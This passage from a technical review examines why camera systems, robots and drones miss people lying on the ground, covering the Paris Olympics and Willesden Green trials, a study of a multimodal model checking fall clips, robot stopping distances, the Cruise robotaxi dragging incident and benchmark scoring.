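Specialised training can also make a detector worse in conditions it used to handle. Huang and Ramanan tested their final detector on the ordinary Los Angeles street images, which they had not included in its training, and reported "lackluster performance". They attributed this to differences in the size and shape of the boxes. Pezzementi's team trained on orchard and street images together, and its detector improved on the streets. It seems sensible to keep ordinary pedestrians in the training images and to test the detector on upright people again after retraining.

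The broadest test of transfer is a fall detection study, *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization* (Ryu and Jung, 2026). It combined 2,697 clips from nine video collections, trained six models on eight collections at a time, and tested them on the ninth. The main score was the chance that a model ranks a random clip of a fall above a random clip without one, so guessing gives 0.5.

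Training on other collections raised the average score of Qwen, a general model for images and text, from 0.82 to 0.91, and that of InternVL, a similar model, from 0.94 to 0.96. An installer who knew only these averages could not have told how much the results differed between places. After this training, the three models of this type scored at least 0.99 on one collection, Le2i, but only 0.74 to 0.85 on another, AI-Hub.

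A model that ranks clips well may still perform poorly in a new place if it keeps its existing threshold. Before the extra training, the LLaVA model had a ranking score of 0.88, but at a fixed threshold of 0.5, its success rates on falls and on other clips averaged only 69%. After training, that average rose to 86%.

When Ryu and Jung used only five clips of falls and five of other activities from the new place, four of the six models did clearly better if they had first trained on the other collections. With all the available local training clips, only two models still clearly benefited. Broad training therefore seems most valuable at a new site with few local clips.

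One of the six models relied on body points from a standard pose detector, which found a usable point in only 71.3% of frames. The model can't recognise a fall from points it never receives, which helps explain why it was among the weakest, with an average of 0.80 and only 0.58 on AI-Hub. The remaining 28.7% isn't a miss rate for fallen people, since the frames include every posture and some may show nobody clearly.

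Ryu and Jung labelled people who stay on the floor after a fall as negative examples, so their scores don't measure how well a model finds a casualty already on the ground.

Retraining a person detector probably helps in places similar to the training footage and helps less, by an unpredictable amount, elsewhere. Using images from many locations and camera heights makes retraining more likely to help at a new site, and adding some images of people on the ground at that site would probably improve the results further. None of these experiments compared one detector's recall for people lying down at an unfamiliar site before and after retraining, so a vendor's claim to have fixed the problem needs to be tested at the site itself.

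## Security cameras that should notice a person on the ground

A fixed camera can watch the same floor all day, so its software has many chances to detect someone who has collapsed, but the camera can't move to get a better view.

### Height, distance and compression

Installers often mount cameras high to protect them from damage and theft. The extra distance and steeper angle can reduce detection quality, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official French assessment of camera software tested around the Paris Olympics.

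A steep view is not always bad for finding someone on the floor, though. If a camera looks down at angle *θ*, a person's height in the image is roughly:

height in pixels = pixels per metre × (body height × cos *θ* + body depth × sin *θ*)

"Body height" is how far the person rises above the floor, and "body depth" is how far they extend along it, away from the camera. The table applies this to a camera 4 metres up, whose image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees. A standing person is modelled as a block 1.7 metres high and 0.3 metres deep. A person lying on the floor is 0.3 metres high, and either 1.7 metres deep if they are lying in line with the camera or 0.5 metres deep if they are lying across its view.

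| Distance along the floor | Standing | Lying with feet towards the camera | Lying across the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 147 pixels | 237 pixels | 83 pixels |
| 4 m | 160 | 160 | 64 |
| 12 m | 86 | 42 | 22 |
| 24 m | 45 | 15 | 10 |

Someone lying almost beneath the camera with their feet towards it appears taller in the image than someone standing there. At 24 metres, a person lying across the view is only 10 pixels high. Many detectors also shrink the image before analysing it. The detector that Warnasooriya and colleagues retrained takes images 640 pixels wide, which would leave this person 5 pixels high. A camera that works well for detecting people walking through a hall may therefore detect people on the floor only in the near half.

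To save space, video compression discards fine texture and updates mainly the parts of the picture that change, so the faint outline of a person in dark clothes lying still on a dark floor may disappear. A slow connection can also reduce the frame rate. The Comité d'évaluation found that cameras connected over 4G sometimes could not send enough images per second for the detection software to work properly.

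### How a motionless body becomes background

Some older systems do not look for people at all. They keep a stored picture of the empty scene, mark anything that differs from it, and update the picture continually so that daylight and moved furniture do not cause endless alarms. A simple version of the update is:

new background = (1 − *α*) × old background + *α* × current frame

Someone lying still gradually becomes part of the background, while someone walking stands out because they never stay in one place for long. After *n* frames, the difference between the motionless person and the stored picture has shrunk to (1 − *α*)ⁿ of its original size.

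Suppose a person's clothes differ from the floor by 60 grey levels, the system ignores differences below 20, and *α* is 0.005. After *n* frames, the difference between the person and the stored picture has shrunk to 60 × 0.995ⁿ. It reaches 20 after about 219 frames, or 22 seconds at ten frames a second, and the system then stops detecting the person. If rescuers later carry the person away, the bare floor no longer matches the stored picture, so the system marks the empty spot.

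Making *α* ten times smaller keeps the person detectable for almost four minutes, but a moved chair or a new shadow is then falsely detected for just as long. Detectors that examine each frame separately do not absorb people into the background. However, a system can still miss a motionless person if it saves computing power by running its detector only when something moves.

### Fewer false alarms, later alerts

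The table uses an invented example with 100 cameras to show how requiring several detections in a row affects false alarms and delays. The software checks each camera once a second and draws a false "person on the ground" box in 2% of frames. It counts an unbroken run of detections as one alarm.

| Detections required in a row | False alarms a day from 100 cameras | Average wait if the detector finds the person in 90% of frames | Average wait if it finds them in 40% |
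|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 169,000 | 1.1 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 2 | 3,400 | 2.3 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| 3 | 68 | 3.7 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 4 | 1.4 | 5.2 seconds | 63 seconds |

Requiring four detections instead of three makes the system tolerable for operators. It adds 1.5 seconds for the well detected person but 39 seconds for the poorly detected one, so a test with clearly visible volunteers would show little of the delay.

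The example assumes that errors come and go at random. Confirmation filters out a reflection that lasts one frame, but not a kerb that looks like a body in every frame. To stop the kerb from causing false alarms, someone has to raise the confidence threshold, exclude that part of the picture or limit how often the camera can raise an alarm. Each of these can also suppress the alarm for a real casualty. If a camera can send only one alert every ten minutes and the kerb triggers one, a person who falls there a minute later waits at least nine minutes for an alert. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, cut its minimum interval between alerts to 30 seconds during the French trial to avoid missing important events.

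Averaging scores over time can also cause a system to miss a fallen person. The indoor system built by Warnasooriya and colleagues scores how closely each detected person matches descriptions such as lying on the floor. It averages the highest score in each frame over up to 15 frames on either side, and raises an alarm at 0.7. A person the detector misses gets no score. If a frame without a detection counts as zero, someone detected in half of the averaged frames would average at most 0.5, which is below the alarm threshold.

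This helps explain why a good detector does not guarantee a good alarm. After retraining, the same detector found 96% of people in abnormal poses, but the complete system scored a random abnormal frame higher than a random normal one only 84% of the time.

### The French trial around the Paris Olympics

A law of May 2023 allowed French police forces and transport operators to run detection software on live camera images at large events on a trial basis. The permitted uses included detecting a person on the ground after a fall. Of the four organisations that took part, only the Paris police and the city of Cannes tried the fallen-person alert. The other two were RATP and the national railway, SNCF.

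The Paris police tested the alert for a person on the ground while setting up the system. The software confused people with objects of similar size in the street and produced so many false alarms that the police left the alert out of the operational phase. In Cannes, the software sometimes identified the pavement as a person on the ground. It also had trouble distinguishing people who had fallen from people who had chosen to sit or lie down. The Comité d'évaluation judged performance "très nettement insatisfaisantes" (clearly very unsatisfactory) and the practical benefit close to nil. Wintics, which supplied the software in Paris, acknowledged the weakness and pointed out that it was known when the contract was awarded.

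The same products did much better at detecting people who entered forbidden areas. During the Olympics, RATP counted 1,222 correct intrusion alerts and 324 false ones. Most intruders are presumably upright, but the difference can't be attributed to posture alone, because detecting a fallen person also requires the software to determine what the person is doing, not just where they are.

The results for abandoned luggage give more direct evidence of a posture problem. The software was supposed to raise an alert if it found a bag with no owner nearby. The Comité d'évaluation reports that the software sometimes failed to detect the owner because they were sitting down, wore colours similar to the floor or wall, or had their legs hidden behind the bags. The software also labelled some seated or motionless people, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects. The report gives no count of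 either error.

The trial shows that false alarms made the fallen-person alert unusable, but it does not give a miss rate for people on the ground. Measuring one would have required people to watch the footage and note what the software failed to flag. The committee asked several times for such checks on a sample, but only some operators did any, and only occasionally. It also wanted staff to stage incidents in front of working cameras.

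During the 2024 film festival in Cannes, the city's alarm software overwhelmed the police officers who used it. It raised 37,194 alarms of all types. The officers, working one per shift, processed 25,639 of them, and none of those required anyone to go to the scene. For later events, the city chose its cameras more carefully and raised the alert threshold. Officers found the results much more manageable, but nobody measured how many real events the system missed because of the higher threshold.

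A low number of alerts can also result from the settings. RATP set the speed threshold for a "crowd movement" so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. The French Senate later concluded that the whole trial's results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the scheme permanent or dropping it.

### The Willesden Green trial in London

Transport for London (TfL) tested a wider set of alerts at Willesden Green Underground station from October 2022 to September 2023. This proof of concept (PoC) used the station's existing analogue cameras, which were about 20 years old. TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* lists "person on floor" among the alerts sent to station supervisors.

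Staff acted out falls in the station to train the software. According to the review, the system then detected several incidents in which passengers had fallen and needed help. It also flagged people sitting with their legs over the platform edge, rough sleepers, and people begging at the entrances. The result is more encouraging than the French one, and it came from older cameras. Training on falls staged in front of the same cameras may have helped.

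The review does not report how many floor alerts, false alarms or missed falls there were, though it gives figures for many other alerts, such as 59 for wheelchairs and 76 for unattended items. Without a count of missed falls, "several incidents" could mean most of the falls that year or a small fraction of them.

TfL's team watched hours of recordings to find fare evasion that the software had missed, and used those examples to improve the software. The number of fare-evasion alerts then rose enormously, so the earlier version had presumably missed a great deal. The team also checked recordings for other types of incident, but the review reports no results for people on the floor.

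Some of the gaps came from technical faults and alert settings rather than image recognition. The system went offline for several days after its mobile data allowance ran out. In another fault, the video equipment sent about 4 million frames in ten minutes instead of the expected 330,000, which stopped the software from processing any. A failed system could look much like a quiet station to supervisors, and TfL added reports on whether each camera was working. Night-shift supervisors also asked for every alert except "person on track" to be turned off while the station was closed. With those alerts off, someone who collapsed would have depended on a colleague noticing.

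### Whether staff would see the person anyway

A common answer to these problems is that the software only has to help trained staff who are watching the screens, so they may still notice a person it misses.

The Comité d'évaluation found that alerts added little at Olympic sites full of police officers, who could see most incidents for themselves. Operators are good at checking a particular feed when they have a reason to. When a stone marten damaged fibre-optic cables near Vincennes on three successive nights, officers identified it by going through the camera images.

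An operator is much less likely to notice a person on the floor in a feed that nothing has flagged. SNCF has about 20,000 cameras in stations and another 50,000 on trains, but only a few dozen video operators. If 50 operators watched only the station cameras, each would have 400. Viewing them one at a time for ten seconds each would take more than an hour. Showing 16 at once would cut this to about four minutes but make a distant person on the floor even smaller.

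Fatigue makes continuous watching less reliable. Warnasooriya and colleagues cite a review, not their own measurements, for the claim that operators' effectiveness falls sharply within minutes. Neither the French nor the London trial measured how often operators noticed an incident without an alert. SNCF compared its software's output with incidents reported to its control room and found that the software had missed none of the types being tested. This comparison could not reveal missed incidents that nobody had reported, and SNCF was not testing the fallen-person alert.

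Even a correct alert may not lead to help. At Willesden Green, where using the system was voluntary, supervisors received about 55 alerts a day and acknowledged just over 60% of them, sometimes hours or days late. TfL later set the system to acknowledge any alert automatically after an hour, which limited the recorded response times but would not have helped a person still on the floor. If software detected 90% of fallen people and staff responded in time to 60% of its alerts, only 54% of those people would get help through the system.

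The French software also did not mark on the image what had triggered an alert, and SNCF's operators sometimes struggled to find the reason. An operator could easily overlook a person sprawled in a corner, only a few dozen pixels long, and might then dismiss a correct alert as false.

### Asking a language model whether someone fell

If false alarms make fallen-person alerts unusable, a second, more capable system could check each alert before it reaches an operator. Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, tested this idea with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that accepts video, sound and text. They gave it short clips from thermal cameras, which show warm bodies but not faces, and asked it in a written prompt whether an upright person had collapsed onto the floor. Both researchers are founders of Senecta, which is developing the monitoring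 system and paid for the study.

The laboratory clips came from a public collection in which six adults staged falls in front of a sensor with only 32 by 24 pixels. For the home test, the researchers recorded a bedroom for eight days at 160 by 120 pixels, with sound, and staged falls there. They also built two conventional fall detectors from the laboratory data. One flags a sudden drop in the height of a warm shape, and the other is a trained classifier called boosted trees. The laboratory figures below are for two people whose recordings the researchers did not use for development or training.

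| System | Laboratory falls recognised | Visible home falls recognised | False alarms at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69% | 4 of 9 | None in 76 hours |
| Sudden-drop rule | 94% | 7 of 9 | 23.9 a day |
| Boosted trees | 100% | 6 of 9 | 14.2 a day |

In the laboratory, the boosted trees looked perfect and the language model mediocre, but in the home the trees raised a false alarm every hour or two, which few households would tolerate. Gemini raised none in ordinary life, but with only 76 hours of data, its true rate could be as high as 1.2 a day. Its 4 out of 9 is also uncertain, with a true rate that could be anywhere from about 19% to 73%. The drop from 69% can't be attributed to the home itself, because the two settings also differed in resolution and sound.

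Much of the model's tendency not to report falls came from one sentence in the prompt, which said that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. Junca and Junca had added it for a camera placed behind a bed, with the floor out of view. When the floor was in view, the model applied the sentence to people lying along the edge of the picture. Its written explanations often described someone losing their balance or collapsing, then ruled out a fall because the person had gone out of view.

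Without that sentence, the model recognised 83% of the laboratory falls and all nine visible falls at home. It still raised no false alarms in a sample of 73 clips from ordinary life, but it labelled both deliberate lie-downs on the floor as falls. The sentence worked much like a confidence threshold, but it had no numerical setting from which anyone could have predicted its effect.

The model also missed more falls at lower image resolutions. It recognised 48% of falls when the researchers reduced the laboratory images to 16 by 12 pixels, and 34% at 8 by 6 pixels. Newer versions of the model were less likely to report a fall. With the same prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised 86% of the laboratory falls, 3.7 Flash recognised 80%, and 3.8 Flash recognised 69%. An automatic update could therefore raise a system's miss rate. The median response time for a home clip was 21 seconds, but for part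 of the study the service took minutes or failed to answer.

The most serious result is that the model flagged none of the 22 home clips that began with someone on the floor after a fall. One of the staged falls included a simulated long lie of about 20 minutes. In the laboratory test, raising no alarm had counted as a success, because the model was not supposed to flag a clip of someone lying on the floor and getting up.

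The model was asked only about a collapse, so this does not show that it was unable to detect a person on the floor. Junca and Junca recommend asking separately whether someone is on the floor now, and for how long. Their system would also need to change when it sends clips to the model. It does so only after detecting movement, usually together with a sound, and an unconscious person may produce neither.

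## Robots that must stop for a person on the ground

A robot driving towards a collapsed person may have only a second or two to detect them, whereas a security camera that detects them a minute late can still bring help. The robot's designers can make it recognise and react to people, or make it stop for anything in its path.

### Recognising people or stopping for anything

Recognition is useful mainly because people need different treatment from boxes. A robot that has recognised a person can slow down early, leave more room and allow for where they might walk next. If the person is on the floor, it can also call for help. Recognition also lets a robot drive past a scrap of packaging film that would stop a simpler machine.

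A robot that uses presence sensing stops for any surface its laser scanner detects inside a protected zone. A kneeling worker, a casualty and a fallen carton all block the beam, so detection does not depend on whether a training set included kneeling people. The robot's typical mistake is to stop needlessly, which wastes time but rarely hurts anyone.

Many robots have both a scanner and a recognition system, and a person's safety depends heavily on how the two are connected. If recognition can only make the robot more cautious, the scanner still protects anyone that recognition misses. If recognition can also cancel a stop, for instance by classifying an obstacle as grass, one mistake removes both protections. This puts fallen people at particular risk, because a low, motionless shape is easy to mistake for clutter.

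### How much distance a stop needs

For either design, the robot has to detect the person while it still has room to brake:

stopping margin = detection distance − (speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration))

The delay runs from the confirmed detection to the moment the brakes act. Suppose a robot travels at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.5 seconds to react and slows by 1 m/s every second. It covers 0.75 metres before braking and 1.125 metres while braking, or 1.875 metres in all. If it detects someone at 1.5 metres, the margin is −0.375 metres. The robot starts braking with 0.75 metres left, so it reaches the person at:

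impact speed = √(1.5² − 2 × 1 × 0.75) = 0.87 m/s

At half the speed, the robot needs only 0.66 metres and stops with 0.84 metres to spare.

A low detection rate uses up this margin. Suppose the person first comes into view at 4 metres, the camera takes ten images a second, and the software requires three detections in a row.

| Share of frames in which the detector finds the person | Average wait | Distance left at confirmation | Stopping margin |
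|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.37 s | 3.4 m | +1.6 m |
| 50% | 1.4 s | 1.9 m | +0.03 m |
| 40% | 2.4 s | 0.3 m | −1.5 m |

At a 50% detection rate, the robot stops just short of the person on average. But the wait varies, and in about 35% of approaches it lasts longer than 1.4 seconds and the robot hits the person. These collisions count as event-level misses, even though the detector is right in half of the frames overall. Like the earlier waiting times, these figures are based on the assumption that frames are independent. They also depend on a constant detection rate, but the rate may change as the robot gets closer.

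### Where presence sensing fails

#### A scan that passes over the body

Many warehouse robots use a scanner that sweeps a single flat plane above the floor. Safety standards check such sensors with simple test bodies, but a person's thickness varies along their length. Suppose the plane is 20 centimetres up, and a fallen person's torso rises 25 centimetres but their legs rise 12. If the robot approaches from the feet, the first surface it measures may be 90 centimetres past them. If it stops half a metre short of that surface, its front will be over the person's legs, 40 centimetres past the feet.

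A scanner tilted upwards by one degree can also miss a person on the ground, because its plane rises 1.7 centimetres per metre and passes over a 25-centimetre trunk at any distance beyond 2.9 metres. The robot in the earlier example could still stop in time, but at 3 m/s its stopping distance would be 6 metres. Lowering the plane to 10 centimetres lets the scanner detect the legs, but a one-degree downward tilt then makes it detect the floor 5.7 metres ahead.

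A depth camera measures distance across a whole image, so it avoids the gap beneath a flat scan. But its software has to separate objects from the floor, and it can mistake a body for the floor. Solbach and Tsotsos show an example in which their floor-finding step classified a fallen person as ground because the body was flat and sloped gently, though it marked part of a shopping bag as an object. Their complete system could still find the person because a separate pose estimator had located the body in the colour image. A robot that relied on the floor-finding step alone would have missed the person.

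#### Tall grass

A tractor cannot cut grass if it stops for every surface in front of it. Its designer might set it to ignore anything lower than 50 centimetres, but it would then also ignore a person lying down, who is only about 30 centimetres high. In tall grass, the tractor must therefore distinguish a body from vegetation. The low scores for mannequins among orchard weeds suggest that detectors have struggled with this too. A thermal camera may help, although dense grass can also block its view. Driving more slowly shortens the tractor's stopping distance but doesn't make a hidden person visible.

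#### A machine that restarts

Fenced machine cells often have a gate switch or a light curtain (a row of beams across the entrance) that stops the machine when a worker goes in. Once the worker has passed through, the entrance is clear again. If they collapse behind a fixture and a colleague resets the machine from outside, it can restart with them inside.

A camera in the cell may not see behind the fixture either. A more dependable method is to record that someone went in and keep the machine stopped until there is proof that they came out. For instance, each worker can take a key from the control panel on entering, and the machine cannot start until every key is back. This works whatever the worker's posture because nothing has to detect them, but it depends on everyone taking a key.

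### Treating unseen space as occupied

A moving robot can use a map that divides the floor into small cells and marks each one as free, occupied or unknown. Under a cautious rule, the robot may enter only cells that its sensors have recently detected as empty, and it must always be able to stop before the first unknown cell. This gives some protection to a person lying behind a pallet, where no sensor can detect them.

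The rule sets a maximum speed for any distance of clear floor:

maximum speed = √(deceleration² × delay² + 2 × deceleration × clear distance) − deceleration × delay

With the same brakes and delay as before, a robot can travel at 2 m/s with 3 metres of clear floor ahead, 1 m/s with 1 metre and 0.62 m/s with half a metre. If a blind corner forces it to cover 2 metres at 0.62 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s, it loses 1.9 seconds. Two hundred such corners in a shift would add just over six minutes, which seems a small delay. However, the rule can also stop a robot when the floor is clear. Solbach and Tsotsos found that reflections on the ground left gaps in their depth data, and a robot following the rule would treat those gaps as obstacles.

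Software that reduces false alarms may also cause a robot to miss fallen people. Antonello, Carraro and colleagues (2017), in *Fast and Robust Detection of Fallen People from a Mobile Robot*, rejected any apparent casualty located in a map cell marked unknown or occupied by furniture. In a room that was new to the software, this raised precision from 0.87 to 0.92 and lowered recall from 0.74 to 0.72. The trade-off looks good on average, but the software is most likely to miss people who collapsed onto furniture or in a part of the room that the robot had never mapped.

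#### A measured cost in needless stops

*Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (Taiwo and Ekechi, 2026) measured the downside of a related rule, which assumes danger when a person's distance from the camera is uncertain. A single ordinary camera locates people well from side to side but poorly in depth, so the rule ignores depth and stops the robot whenever someone's sideways distance is below a limit.

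The sideways distance can never be greater than the true distance, so if the positions are accurate, the rule catches every person who is too close. It also stops the robot for people far in front of or behind it. The true danger zone is a disc around the robot, while the rule covers a strip through the whole scene. If people are spread evenly, the share of stops that are justified is the area of the disc divided by the area of the strip:

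share justified = π × (distance limit + robot radius) / (2 × depth of the scene)

With a limit of 0.5 metres, a robot radius of 0.3 metres and a scene 12 metres deep, about 10% of stops are justified. Taiwo and Ekechi tested the idea by adding simulated, stationary robots to recordings of 898 pedestrians. With the annotated positions, the rule missed no danger, but only 5.6% to 31.9% of its stop decisions were justified, depending on the scene and the limit. The robots stood still for 22% to 52% of the time with nobody inside the limit.

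### When the detector misses the person

Taiwo and Ekechi then replaced the annotated positions with those from a real detector, YOLOv8m-Pose. The cameras were mounted well above the pedestrians, an unusual view for a detector trained on everyday photographs. The detector found 43% of people in a street scene called Zara01 and 26% outside a hotel. In a six-frame check of a third scene, filmed from almost directly overhead, it found 9%, so the researchers did not use it there.

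The table compares three stopping rules with a limit of 0.5 metres. The first uses the estimated distance on the ground, and the second uses only the sideways distance. The third adds a safety margin of twice the estimated position error to the limit. "Danger missed" is the share of dangerous moments when the robot had no instruction to stop.

| Rule | Danger missed, street | Time stopped needlessly, street | Danger missed, hotel | Time stopped needlessly, hotel |
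|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground distance | 40.6% | 1.1% | 71.4% | 1.1% |
| Sideways distance only | 13.0% | 20.6% | 51.2% | 14.6% |
| Ground distance with margin | 15.1% | 11.7% | 46.7% | 14.0% |

Cautious rules reduced the danger, but none could make up for the system's failure to locate some people. Taiwo and Ekechi counted each person and robot as a pair to find the cause. Counted this way, the ground-distance rule missed 56.7% of dangerous moments in the street. Missing position estimates accounted for 33.0 percentage points of that, and wrong estimates for the other 23.7. Outside the hotel, missing estimates accounted for 64.2 of 77.5 points. Some of these people had a detection box but no usable position, because the software also needed a confident estimate of where the nose was.

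The per-robot figures probably understate the risk to someone lying alone, with no other pedestrian nearby to make the robot stop. In the street, the sideways rule missed 13.0% of dangerous moments per robot but 38.8% per pair, because a robot that stopped for one pedestrian could also protect another the detector had missed.

The study used ordinary pedestrians, so it does not measure whether detectors miss crouching or fallen people more often than standing ones. Its cameras looked down on the pedestrians, whereas most robots carry a camera below head height. The robots never moved, so the study did not test braking. It is useful because it separates the detector's misses from the effects of the chosen stopping rule, and the same method would work equally well on recordings of people on the ground.

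### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its lane. It stopped, then drove on with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to carry out a technical investigation and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the company's dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with a California regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the two investigations into one timeline. The main steps are listed below, with times measured from the robotaxi's impact.

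| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | A Nissan in the next lane hits the woman, in view of the robotaxi's camera |
| −2.0 s | The robotaxi's software loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.3 s | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi sends commands to steer and brake |
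| 0 s | It hits her at about 30 km/h |
| +0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| +1.83 s | It starts moving again |
| +8.8 s | It stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h |

Before the first collision, the software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute as she walked along the street and into the crossing. It then lost its stable track of her. According to Koopman, the car still braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead and treated it as a possible vulnerable road user. A design that braked only for tracked pedestrians might have hit her without braking.

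The car braked too late to prevent the impact. Exponent calculated that it could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane. The stopping formula gives a similar result. At just under 30 km/h, with firm braking of 8 m/s², the car needed 4.2 of the available 6.6 metres to stop. It therefore had to start braking within about 0.28 seconds, but it sent the braking command after 0.53 seconds.

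#### Why the car moved again

Carrier Management (2024), citing Exponent's findings, reports that after the impact much of the woman's body was outside the lidar's view, but her legs were not. Koopman adds that her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a wide-angle camera on the car's left side. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

The car also misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it began pulling over to the kerb, a programmed response meant to clear the road after a minor crash. An error in its map contributed to the decision. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. It stopped again only because a front wheel was spinning against the woman's body and the software detected a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise, it might have dragged her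 as far as 30 metres.

This resembles restarting a machine cell with someone inside. The car had recently tracked a person, detected another vehicle hitting her and registered an impact of its own, but it could move again without first locating her. Under the cautious rule, the space beneath the car would have counted as occupied, and the car would have stayed still until a person had checked. Koopman recommends that a vehicle wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision, and not move until the position of everyone nearby is clear, including anyone underneath it.

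Waiting can also cause harm, because a car stopped in a lane after a scraped bumper can delay an ambulance. Stationary Cruise cars had blocked San Francisco streets before, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have encouraged Cruise to design cars that cleared the road quickly. But this car had hit something that its software treated as a possible person, so waiting even a minute would have been worth the delay.

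#### How far posture explains it

The collision is hard to use as a test of whether a detector recognises fallen people. The software lost track of the woman as she was hit and thrown, when her posture, her motion and the Nissan beside her had all changed the view. After the robotaxi hit her, she was too close to its sensors for most of them to capture her whole body. Her posture may have made her legs harder to classify, but the investigations' findings can't be used to separate its effect from those of the other factors.

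Accounts also differ on how much the car should have foreseen. According to Carrier Management, Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident. Koopman points out that 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility. Even if the first collision was unforeseeable, the decision to drive on afterwards did not depend on foresight.

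The reports are limited as evidence because Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, GM (Smith, 2024), and parts of Exponent's report are redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, so the admitted failures are more credible than the excuses.

### Robots that look for people on the ground

Unlike a robot that must stop for a person, a search robot can usually take several seconds over a detection, but it must not leave an area while someone undetected is still there.

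Antonello and colleagues built an early indoor example at the University of Padua. Their robot carried a depth sensor 1.16 metres above the floor and used no colour data, so it could work in the dark. The software divided everything below 66 centimetres into small three-dimensional patches and classified each as part of a person or not. It then grouped the likely body patches and checked whether each group had the size and make-up of a person. This let it separate a fallen person from a sofa or wall they were touching, which simpler methods did poorly.

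The robot found 78% of fallen people from single views in one laboratory and 74% in another that was new to the software. It did better by combining views as it moved, because a person the sensor misses from one side may be easy to find from another. It confirmed a person only after at least five detections within a metre of each other, at a rate of at least one a second. On each of eight patrols, it found all four people on the floor, with one false alarm overall.

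The robot's 32 finds out of 32 are a small sample. The true rate could be as low as 89% even if the finds were independent, and they were not, because the robot patrolled the same two rooms repeatedly. The method was also unsuitable for emergency stops because the software checked its accumulated detections only every ten seconds, and a robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 15 metres in that time.

Solbach and Tsotsos tested their stereo-camera system in the same year, on a robot that they pushed by hand. It recognised 93% of 30 staged falls in a home. They also report 91.2% for 20 falls in an office, but 91.2% of 20 is not a whole number, so the percentage must be of something else. Here too, the system recognised some people only after the robot had moved to another angle. It judged someone fallen if the average position of their body points, or of the points on their head and shoulders, was less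 than 70 centimetres above the ground. The researchers chose that height partly to exclude kneeling people, so the rule would not suit a robot's emergency stop.

#### Drone searches in poor light

Drones can search much larger areas, but people are small in the images and conditions are often bad. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) altered two collections of aerial search images to imitate smoke, dust, floodwater, rain, darkness and other conditions. One of the collections, SARD, shows actors playing injured or lost people. The researchers used clear images to train three detectors and choose a confidence threshold for each, then kept the thresholds fixed, as a search team would have to during a flight.

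The table shows YOLOv11's recall on SARD.

| Condition | Share of people found |
|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 89.1% |
| Heavy rain | 85.5% |
| Thick smoke | 39.1% |
| Thick dust | 5.8% |
| One third of the light | 18.4% |
| 13% of the light | 0.7% |
| 4.5% of the light | 0% |

In the darkest setting, which imitates dim dusk rather than complete darkness, all three detectors found nobody in either collection. A lower confidence threshold would not have helped, because average precision, which takes every threshold into account, also fell to about zero. The moderately dark images still contained some usable information, because at one third of the light on the other collection, HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN found 45% of people while RT-DETR found none in the same pictures.

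Simulated darkness may differ from real darkness, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani also ran YOLOv11 on 300 real night images from drones. It found 2 of 759 people. Those images show lit city streets, unlike the SARD scenes the detector was trained on, so the misses can't be attributed to darkness alone. Extra training on moderately dark images raised recall in the darkest simulated setting from zero to 19%, but the retrained detector still found only 4 of the 759 people.

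Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not report recall by posture, so the results cannot show whether people lying down go undetected sooner than people standing. When the detectors still found someone, the box was usually in the right place, so few obviously wrong boxes would alert an operator that the system was failing.

A drone can measure the light around it, and the researchers suggest using this measurement to warn operators when the detector is unreliable. A search team could also keep a field marked as unsearched on its map if the drone flew over it in light too poor for the detector, then send someone back with a thermal camera or on foot.

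## What existing benchmarks and safety standards test

Buyers of cameras and robots can rarely stage accidents to test them, so they have to rely on benchmark scores or safety certificates. Both depend on which people, dummies or objects the testers used. Several image benchmarks include people who are sitting or lying down but leave them out of the score, and the main braking tests for cars use a dummy that stands, walks or runs.

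### The log-average miss rate

Street benchmarks commonly rank detectors by the log-average miss rate, which combines miss rates at several false-alarm rates into one figure. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2019), in *EuroCity Persons*, the journal version of their paper on the European street images, use nine false-alarm rates from 0.01 to 1 per image, each about 1.8 times the one before:

log-average miss rate = exp(average of the natural logarithms of the nine miss rates)

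Suppose a detector misses 20% of people at the three lowest false-alarm rates, 10% at the next three and 5% at the three highest. Its ordinary average miss rate is 11.7%, and its log-average miss rate is 10%.

Because the score averages logarithms, halving any one of the nine miss rates improves it by the same 7%. Cutting the miss rate from 40% to 20% at one false alarm per hundred images therefore counts the same as cutting it from 2% to 1% at one false alarm per image, although the first improvement would matter far more to a security guard.

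Four of the nine rates are also above 0.1 false alarms per image, the most that Pezzementi and colleagues considered reasonable for an automated system. On their farm camera, those four rates would produce between 1.3 and 7.5 false alarms a second. Part of a good log-average score can therefore come from settings that produce too many false alarms for an automated system.

### The "reasonable" subset

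A benchmark's main score usually covers only the people a detector could fairly be expected to find. Zhang and colleagues followed the Caltech benchmark in calling this group the "reasonable" subset. In CityPersons, it contains pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with no more than 35% of the body hidden. Braun and colleagues set the limits at 40 pixels and 40%, and describe the Caltech subset as having no partial occlusion. Two "reasonable" scores may therefore cover quite different groups of people.

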